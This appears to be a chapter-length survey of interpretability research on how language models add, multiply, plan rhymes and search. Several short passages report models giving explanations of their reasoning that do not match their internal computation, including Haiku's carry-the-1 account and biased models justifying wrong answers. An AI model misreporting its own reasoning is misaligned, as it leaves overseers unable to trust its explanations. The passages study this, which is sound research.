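Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied some of the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and reached a different conclusion. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number *n* roughly as a point on a helix. Activity along one direction increases steadily with *n*, while the positions on four circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. These give nine coordinates: *n*, and cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*) for each period *T*. One can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, much as small networks do in modular addition.

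| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles, which is also the angle for 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

The large circle alone would identify the answer if the model were perfectly precise, but it puts 94 and 95 only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the circle of ten. The large circle therefore gives the approximate value and the circle of ten gives the last digit, somewhat like tens and units in ordinary notation.

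In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later ones turn it into a token. To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activity for a number with values calculated from the helix alone. This had most of the effect of inserting the real activity. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order did not work, so the formula's flexibility alone can't explain the fit.

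They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. In some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and rounding down, a helix preserved less of the useful information than a general-purpose summary of the activity, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

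The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe how individual neurons use them. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 has a response that repeats every ten numbers, so it could be using the circle of ten. But until someone finds the combining step, the evidence for many partial rules is stronger than for a single algorithm.

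### 36 + 59 by two paths

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. They trained a second model to imitate the original model's feed-forward networks using 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and mapped which features influence which. They then changed those features in the original model to check the results.

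For 36 + 59, the model works along two main paths at the same time.

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and the answer is 95 because it is closer. Haiku works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer in parallel and uses the rough size in place of a carry, whereas a calculator has to add the units before it can carry.

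Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the model's answer to 98, and suppressing those for the 9 in 59 changed it to 91. The answer stayed in the nineties both times, as one would expect if a separate path estimates its size.

The step from 6 and 9 to 5 is a lookup in the table of single-digit sums, which most people have memorised too. But the model uses the same "6 + 9" feature in texts that contain no sum, so it isn't simply recalling a sentence that contains "36 + 59 = 95". One of these texts is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

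The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This schoolbook method doesn't match the computation they found inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating written explanations, separately from learning to add. Asking a model whether it searches therefore can't settle the question.

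The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then the imitation model captured only part of what the real model does. The changes in the answer support the path for the last digit fairly well, but the researchers may have missed other contributions to the sum.

### Why training missed multiplication

Multiplication is much harder to learn. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but less than 1 per cent of whole answers. A network with 12 layers did no better.

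To see where the difficulty lies, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on in one factor and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on in the other. The running total at place *k* is

*t*ₖ = (sum of *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*) + the carry from place *k* − 1.

The last digit of *t*ₖ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits become the next carry. One of the study's examples is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965.

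| Place | Products of digits | Running total | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Thousands | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×0 + 3×5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

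The units digit depends on one product, but the thousands digit depends on ten, because carries bring in the products for all the lower digits. The network quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds, but it never learned the four digits in between. All the remaining error came from those four digits, and training stalled because small changes to the weights no longer reduced it.

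Bai and colleagues compared this network with one of the same size that they trained differently. At first, the second network's training examples included the written steps of each calculation. With every pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of the steps, until only the problem and the answer were left. The second network got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps.

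In the network that succeeded, attention heads in the first layer each pick out one digit from each factor and store information about their product at an earlier position in the text. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer read from the positions that hold the products it needs. A probe could also recover the running total much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed. The network calculates in several steps and keeps its intermediate results, without comparing options. This is closer to a calculator's method than anything the researchers found in language models.

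The researchers then went back to ordinary training and added one task, predicting the running total at each digit. A two-layer network now reached 99 per cent accuracy without seeing written steps. A network of this size can evidently represent the calculation, so the earlier failure came from the training, as with the star graphs.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication requires distant digits to interact only because transformers receive numbers as a single line of tokens. If the products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is consistent with the finding about training, since a transformer that reads a line of tokens still has to learn the distant connections.

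These failures concern networks that must answer without writing anything down, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots. A model that writes out its working can handle one small product at a time, and a model with access to tools can send both numbers to an ordinary program and copy the result. Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may use such a program. A model that does this is using a calculator, so its correct answers don't show how the network itself does arithmetic.

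### Looking up the training text

People who doubt that language models calculate often say that the models retrieve instead. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, for example, calls this approximate retrieval. On this view, a language model puts together something that resembles the text it learned from, with no guarantee that it is correct, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly.

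Gallagher (2024), in *Faith and Fate*, defends a similar view using multiplication experiments from 2023. In one, researchers gave GPT-3 extra training on products of up to two digits by three digits. It then solved 92 to 100 per cent of problems of those sizes, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Models also tended to solve the parts of a problem that appeared often in their training data. Gallagher suggests that it is often more accurate to think of such models as "search engines", which recall roughly similar examples and stitch them together.

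This is search in the sense of retrieval, and the evidence for it comes from models several generations old. Gallagher also mentions that other researchers changed how a transformer tracks each digit's place. It could then add far longer numbers than those in its training, though multiplication improved less. If transformers could only recall similar examples, it is hard to see why this change would help.

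A more direct test is to find out which training documents an answer depends on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) for two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 simple mathematical questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for which it wrote out its steps.

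The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer's probability changed. Since nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with the formula

−∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*.

Here ∇*f* shows how the log-probability of the answer changes as each weight changes, and ∇*L* shows the same for the model's error on the document. The matrix *H* describes how the training error curves around the final weights. Roughly, a document scores highly if a little more training on it would make the answer more likely.

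The researchers scored five million documents for every question and looked for the answer in the top 500.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | None |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps among the five million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence. The influential documents often explained a method instead. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included some that calculate it in code or with the formula (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁) for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, which used different numbers.

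The results from Ruis and colleagues are good evidence that the models didn't copy their mathematical answers from the training text, but they are less conclusive about what the models did instead. The five million documents were only a sample, and the models might depend on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such easy problems, and they are probably right. Their estimate also covered only the feed-forward weights. The results suggest that on these tasks the models work more like a calculator than a search engine, since applying a learned formula to new numbers is calculation. But they don't show what happens within a single pass, and tasks this simple leave little reason to compare options.

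### What attention looks up

Even when a model recalls a fact, the fact comes from its weights, because the training text isn't available when the model runs. One common view treats the feed-forward networks as a kind of memory. Each neuron's input weights match a pattern, and its output weights add something to the vector when that pattern occurs. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 works this way.

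Researchers call these two sets of weights "keys" and "values", which are also the names of two of the vectors in attention, so the two kinds of lookup are easy to confuse. Boykis, for instance, calls the whole process of answering "2+2" a lookup in "an enormous hashtable" of human knowledge, and says that attention compares each token with those in "the reference text (the model)". Attention actually compares each token only with tokens in the text so far.

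Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The code for the blue locker is 7143" and ends with "The code for the blue locker is". A query at the last position can match keys near the earlier sentence, and attention then copies information about 7143 forward. If someone changes the number to 2968, the values change too, and the model can answer 2968 even though its weights are the same and neither code was in its training data. If someone deletes the first sentence, there is no code for attention to copy. Training still determines what kinds of things match, because it sets the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values.

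## Planning and searching in language models

People who say that a language model searches may mean that the search happens within a single forward pass. They may also mean that the model searches by generating text and then using it as input, as when a chatbot tries an approach, finds an error and starts again, or that a separate program runs the model many times and chooses among the results. A system can search in one of these ways without searching in the others. AlphaZero, for instance, searches with its tree-search program whether or not its network looks ahead.

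At each new position, the forward pass uses the written tokens and also, through attention, the keys and values from all earlier positions. These can carry much more information than the words written there. If the layers select the last word of a sentence at its beginning, later passes can use that word long before it appears in the text. This hidden planning happens inside the layers, but it usually extends over several passes.

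### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining rhyme and meaning only when it reached the last word.

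When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" more often and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the original line by activating features for comparisons. The model had therefore worked backwards from the planned word to a phrase that could lead to it.

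Inserting a feature for "green" at the line break made the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The same change had no effect at any other position. When the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

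This is good evidence that an internal plan can shape a whole line, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

The result meets part of the definition of candidate search, because the model represents at least two possible endings and changing their strength changes the choice. But the researchers altered the strengths directly, so the experiment doesn't show that the model evaluates how good a line each ending would allow. The model might recall words with the right sound and favour the one most closely associated with carrots and hunger. Researchers could test for evaluation by changing how well "rabbit" fits the poem, then checking whether an internal score for "rabbit" changes before the model chooses.

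### Preparation or by-product

A model can also have information about later words without planning. Someone who reads "The capital of France" will think of Paris before reaching the word, because Paris is relevant to understanding the phrase. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for such information. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is useless there but will help later. In the alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, the computation that is best for the current token also helps with later ones.

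Myopic training can test whether a language model pre-caches, meaning that it computes information at one position to help with later predictions. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each position to improve both the prediction there and later predictions that draw on it through attention. Myopic training removes the second influence. A myopic model can still read whatever earlier positions contain, but training never adjusts the computation at those positions to make it more useful later. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary model must benefit from pre-caching.

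Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task that makes preparation valuable. At each position *n*, the network receives a random number *x*ₙ and a switch *z*ₙ that is either 0 or 1. The correct output is

*y*ₙ = *z*ₙ Σ sin(10*x*ₙ₋ᵢ) + (1 − *z*ₙ)*x*ₙ,

where the sum covers the previous ten numbers. When the switch is 0, the network only has to return the current number. When it is 1, the network needs ten sines, which are much easier to add up if each earlier position has already calculated its own.

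Probes showed that a two-layer transformer with ordinary training learned to calculate the sine at each position in its first layer, then gather and add the earlier sines in its second. The transformer did this even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, so that about 90 per cent of the sines were never needed. With the switch on 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.003. The myopic network's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would have got by always answering zero.

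Ordinary text gave a very different result. The researchers trained a small language model with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights. Its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. The ordinary model therefore typically gave the correct token a probability about 13 per cent higher than the myopic model did. A model that could not read earlier positions had an error of 5.33, so most of the benefit of context did not depend on pre-caching.

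Preparing for later tokens also made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues trained a separate model that used the ordinary model's stored activity but was optimized only for predicting the next token. The separate model's error was just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest one tested, which had 2.8 billion weights. That is small for a language model, so we can't infer from the experiment how much current commercial systems pre-cache. Pre-caching is also not the same as search, since the network that stores sines prepares for the future but has no options to choose between.

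### How common is planning?

The rhyme study covered one commercial model, and later researchers have looked for similar planning in models with public weights. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions that something must meet to count as planning.

1. An internal representation of a later word or idea must cause the model to produce it. They call this forward planning.
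2. The same representation must also cause the model to write words that prepare for it. They call this backward planning.

A probe alone can't show that either condition holds. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its later tokens, even though continuing the sequence takes no planning. A representation of "Austin" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" meets the second condition only if it also helps cause the model to write "is".

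Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an", but only because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. On a similar task, some models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

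Inside the models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and making them five times stronger corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, which makes sense because "a" is far more common and a model can usually choose it without planning.

The Qwen models planned less when writing couplets, which require planning over a longer distance. The largest produced a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words it wrote before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than its original words had. The models usually began the second line with little planning, then used attention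 near the end of that line to retrieve the sound from the first. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14-billion-weight model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found planning much more widespread, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They took the average activity at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, subtracted it from the average for another sound, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single position. In one poem, the first line ended in "wing" and the model had continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the researchers steered it towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

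To check whether the earlier words in the second line of a couplet led up to the rhyme, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the models to supply the missing word. Any preference for the original rhyme sound had to come from the words that remained. All the models restored that sound more often than chance. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with further training to follow instructions.

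In their test of backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. This may have hidden any smaller influence from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues' test is better at detecting such an influence, though it doesn't show that the influence is large.

Another difficulty is that steering on the last word of the first line, which worked in all of Maar and colleagues' models, would also work on a model that improvised its rhymes. If steering made such a model treat "wing" as "bright", it would rhyme with "bright" even without planning ahead. Steering at the line break is more informative, because it works only if the model has already moved some information about the rhyme to that position. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

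*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined this difference in models of up to 70 billion weights. A probe at the line break in a couplet could predict the coming rhyme word, generally better in larger models. But in ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyme word was also about eight tokens away on average, so representing a later word was evidently useful in the couplets in a way that it usually isn't in ordinary text.

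They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme initially depended on the last word of the first line. Around layer 30, it began to depend on the line break instead, and replacing the activations there redirected up to 63 per cent of the rhymes. That estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, with an uncertainty range of 48 to 78 per cent. Five attention heads carried most of the information. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect, even where the probe had worked well.

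These findings make Maar and colleagues' description of planning as a "universal mechanism" too strong, at least for longer plans. Choosing "an" before "accountant" seems common in capable models, but committing to a rhyme at the line break does not. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Training data or design details might matter, but these studies don't identify the cause.

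Other measurements also suggest that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that, when Llama and Qwen generated random samples, information about later tokens fell sharply with distance but became stronger as the models' own output accumulated. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found a steady decline with distance for text that followed a formal grammar, but on another task the early computation still held comparatively large amounts of information about distant tokens. Both studies measure how well a model's activity predicts later tokens, which does not establish planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

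Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason training produces so little long-range planning. As with the star graphs, a model in training receives the correct earlier words even when it would have written different ones. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" and the model continues from there. Training on the model's own output would make it continue from its mistakes, which might encourage more planning.

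### Looking for a textbook search

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers know too little about the algorithms inside generative AI because the field has concentrated on making models larger. They propose starting with a task that well-known algorithms can solve, predicting what each would look like inside a model, and testing those predictions. They also want researchers to collect the simple operations that models use, such as copying an item or detecting a duplicate, and work out how these combine into longer procedures.

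In one example, researchers gave two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion weights, a description of rooms and the connections between them. The rooms formed a small tree, and the models had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given path from the lobby to a goal was valid. The researchers considered depth-first search, which follows one branch at a time, and breadth-first search, which examines all the rooms one step away, then all those two steps away.

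If a model carried out one step of a breadth-first or depth-first search in each layer, the pair of rooms with the most similar activity in each layer might reveal the order of the steps. Eberle and colleagues compared this order with every possible run of the two algorithms. On average, only 18 per cent of the steps matched breadth-first search in sequence, and 24 per cent matched depth-first search. The larger model matched neither algorithm well.

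Attention patterns were clearer in the smaller model. From the last position, the model attended more to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the wrong one in 14 of its 32 layers, and more to the wrong path in only three. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and attention shifted to the correct response around layer 19. Eberle and colleagues take this as a sign that the models gradually concentrate on the relevant path instead of searching exhaustively.

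The mismatch is only weak evidence against search in general. A network that doubles the length of its known routes in each round would fail the same test, because it examines many pairs of rooms at once. Similarity between two rooms' vectors also might not mean that the model is considering a move between them. The researchers did not change any internal activity to see whether the answer changed. Their result makes it unlikely that the model copies either textbook algorithm layer by layer on this one small graph, but it does not rule out other procedures.

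Subbarao Kambhampati and others object more generally that a system which spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. Maar and colleagues reply that such a system could still use simpler, heuristic planning, as people do when they speak. This seems right for rhymes, which need only a little preparation. Problems that require many dependent steps are much more likely to exceed what a model can do in a single pass, and models usually work through those in writing.

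### Searching on the page

Written reasoning can show every part of a candidate search. Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers that add up to 15 and multiply to 54. It might write that 5 and 10 multiply to 50, which is too small, and that 6 and 9 multiply to 54, which is correct. The text contains two candidates, an evaluation of each and a choice. As with the 3-SAT solver, the search takes place over the whole text, not within one pass.

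Some models learn to search from examples. Eberle and colleagues mention projects such as *Stream of Search* (2024) that train models on written records of exploring options and backtracking, much like the transformers that learned from records of A* search.

The behaviour can also appear with less direct teaching. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards correct answers. During this training, R1 began to reconsider its earlier steps, in what its developers called an "aha moment". Eberle and colleagues point out that worked solutions in its original training text may already have contained similar backtracking. Reinforcement learning might then have made an existing behaviour more frequent instead of creating a new one. They also suggest that if a model searches in writing, its forward passes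 may be free to specialise in other operations.

Written steps don't necessarily reveal how a model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Researchers later found the same problem in newer reasoning models. When a text appears to compare three options, the model might therefore have chosen one before writing about any of them. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is a milder example of an explanation that doesn't match the computation.

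Researchers can test whether a model's written steps affect its choice by altering them. If a model writes that option A fails and then chooses B, they could change the text to say that A succeeds and let the model continue. If it still chooses B, that part of the text probably did not determine the choice. If it switches to A, the written evaluation helps determine the choice, whatever else happens inside the layers.

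### Losing track, and erasing finished work

A systematic search has to keep track of which options it has tried and which remain, which is hard in a growing text. Small transformers trained to write out depth-first search had particular trouble going back many steps. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) shows how a written search can break down as problems get larger, and tests a way to prevent it.

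One of the tasks Yang and colleagues used resembles a game in which two players take turns setting yes-or-no variables. One player tries to make a logical formula true, the other tries to make it false, and the task is to determine whether the first can always succeed. A conventional program can solve this by trying both values of each variable, much as the search program plays noughts and crosses. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on written records of this procedure.

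The table compares a baseline without written reasoning, a network with an ordinary chain of thought, and PENCIL. The "matching steps" row gives the trace rate for the ordinary chain of thought, which measures how closely its written steps follow the correct procedure. All figures are percentages.

| | 4 variables | 6 variables | 8 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, correct answers | 82 | 68 | 69 | 66 |
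| Chain of thought, correct answers | 100 | 94 | 72 | 73 |
| Chain of thought, matching steps | 100 | 93.9 | 49.4 | 32.8 |
| PENCIL, correct answers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With ten variables, the ordinary network still answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly, only slightly more than the baseline, although its written steps mostly departed from the procedure. Each question has only two possible answers, so a network can often be right even when its search has gone wrong. Accuracy is therefore a misleading measure of how well the network searches.

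PENCIL erases work that the model no longer needs. The network writes one marker when it starts a sub-problem, a second before the answer to that sub-problem, and a third after the answer. As soon as the third marker appears, a simple program deletes the markers and the working, and keeps only the answer:

earlier text + working + answer → earlier text + answer.

For the five-condition formula discussed earlier, a PENCIL-style solver could work through every possibility with A true, then keep only the result that none of them succeeds. It would then try A false without reading all the failed attempts. The same rule applies to nested sub-problems, so the text needs to hold only the current branch and a few results from finished ones. The number of branches can double with each variable, but the length of one branch grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

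With ten variables, PENCIL reduced the longest text in the game-like task from 151,661 tokens to 649. It also solved 97 per cent of Einstein's puzzles with a network of just 25 million weights and a context window of 2,048 tokens. In these puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out the color of each of five houses and the nationality, pet and other details of its occupant.

This is clear evidence of candidate search in writing. The network writes down options, works out whether each leads to a solution, and uses the results. But it learned the procedure from written examples, as the transformers trained on 3-SAT did, and a fixed rule outside the network does the erasing. The experiments show that a small transformer can carry out a long search reliably if its text stays manageable.

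### Several paths in one vector

At a junction in a graph, a language model can write "left" or "right", but a single token normally can't represent both routes. The two-layer transformer in *Reasoning by Superposition* avoids this limit by passing on a vector instead of a token. The vector represents every vertex reached so far, and the method is known as continuous chain of thought.

A simplified version shows why this works. Each vertex has its own vector of length one, all the vectors are at right angles to each other, and adding the vectors of a set of vertices gives the vector for that set. The example graph has edges A→B, A→D, B→C, D→E and C→F, and the starting vertex is A.

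| Step | Vertices in the sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | A, B, D |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F |

At each step, the network finds the edges that begin at a vertex in the current sum and adds the vertices at their other ends. It follows both branches at once, so it doesn't need to select B or D first. Suppose the question is whether F or an unconnected vertex, G, can be reached. The dot product of the final sum with F's vector is 1, and with G's vector it is 0, so the network outputs F.

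A model that wrote one vertex at a time might follow A→D→E to a dead end and have to go back. Searching with the vector takes three steps and no backtracking. However, the vector needs at least as many numbers as there are vertices to give each vertex a direction at right angles to all the others. In a shorter vector, some directions overlap slightly, which adds noise to the comparison at the end.

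This construction performs something very like breadth-first search. Like the transformers that merge sets of reachable vertices, it is a better example of general-purpose search than of candidate search, because it compares options only at the end.

### Programs that run a model many times

The simplest way to add search to a language model is to leave the model unchanged and write a program that calls it. In best-of-*n* sampling, the program asks the model the same question *n* times, scores each answer and returns the one with the highest score.

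Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. Three samples from a model might be:

- 8 + 8 + 7 + 4 = 27
- (8 − 4) × 7 − 8 = 20
- (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 = 24

A short checking program can confirm that the last answer uses the right numbers and equals 24. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability

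1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Ten attempts raise the chance of finding an answer to about 89 per cent if each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, but to only about 1 per cent if each has a one in a thousand chance. Repeated attempts also help less when the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

Tree search checks partial answers as well. The program prompts the model for possible first steps, which might include 8 + 8 = 16, leaving 4, 7 and 16, or 8 ÷ 8 = 1, leaving 1, 4 and 7. The program then uses the model, or a separate scoring program, to pick the more promising position. If that is 1, 4 and 7, it prompts the model for steps from there. Adding 7 and 1 leaves 4 and 8, which can't make 24, so the program goes back to 1, 4 and 7. Subtracting 1 from 7 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

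The scores only guide the search, so it can still succeed when one is wrong. No combination of 4, 7 and 16 makes 24, but a program that tried those numbers first could return to the other branch after exhausting the possibilities. If it had discarded that branch to save time, it would fail. Tree search therefore depends on how well the model proposes steps, how well the scores rank them and how many alternatives the program keeps.

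Both methods are candidate search by the definition used here, even if every forward pass of the model uses only heuristics, because the program keeps the candidates, obtains their scores and chooses among them. The same model might answer one user directly and another through a program that examines hundreds of attempts, so whether "it searches" depends on which system the user has.

The checker often limits what such a program can do. A program can easily verify that an expression equals 24, but it has no comparable test for whether an essay is persuasive or a plan is wise. In those cases it has to rely on scores from another model, and generating more candidates makes it more likely that one will score well because of a flaw in the scoring.
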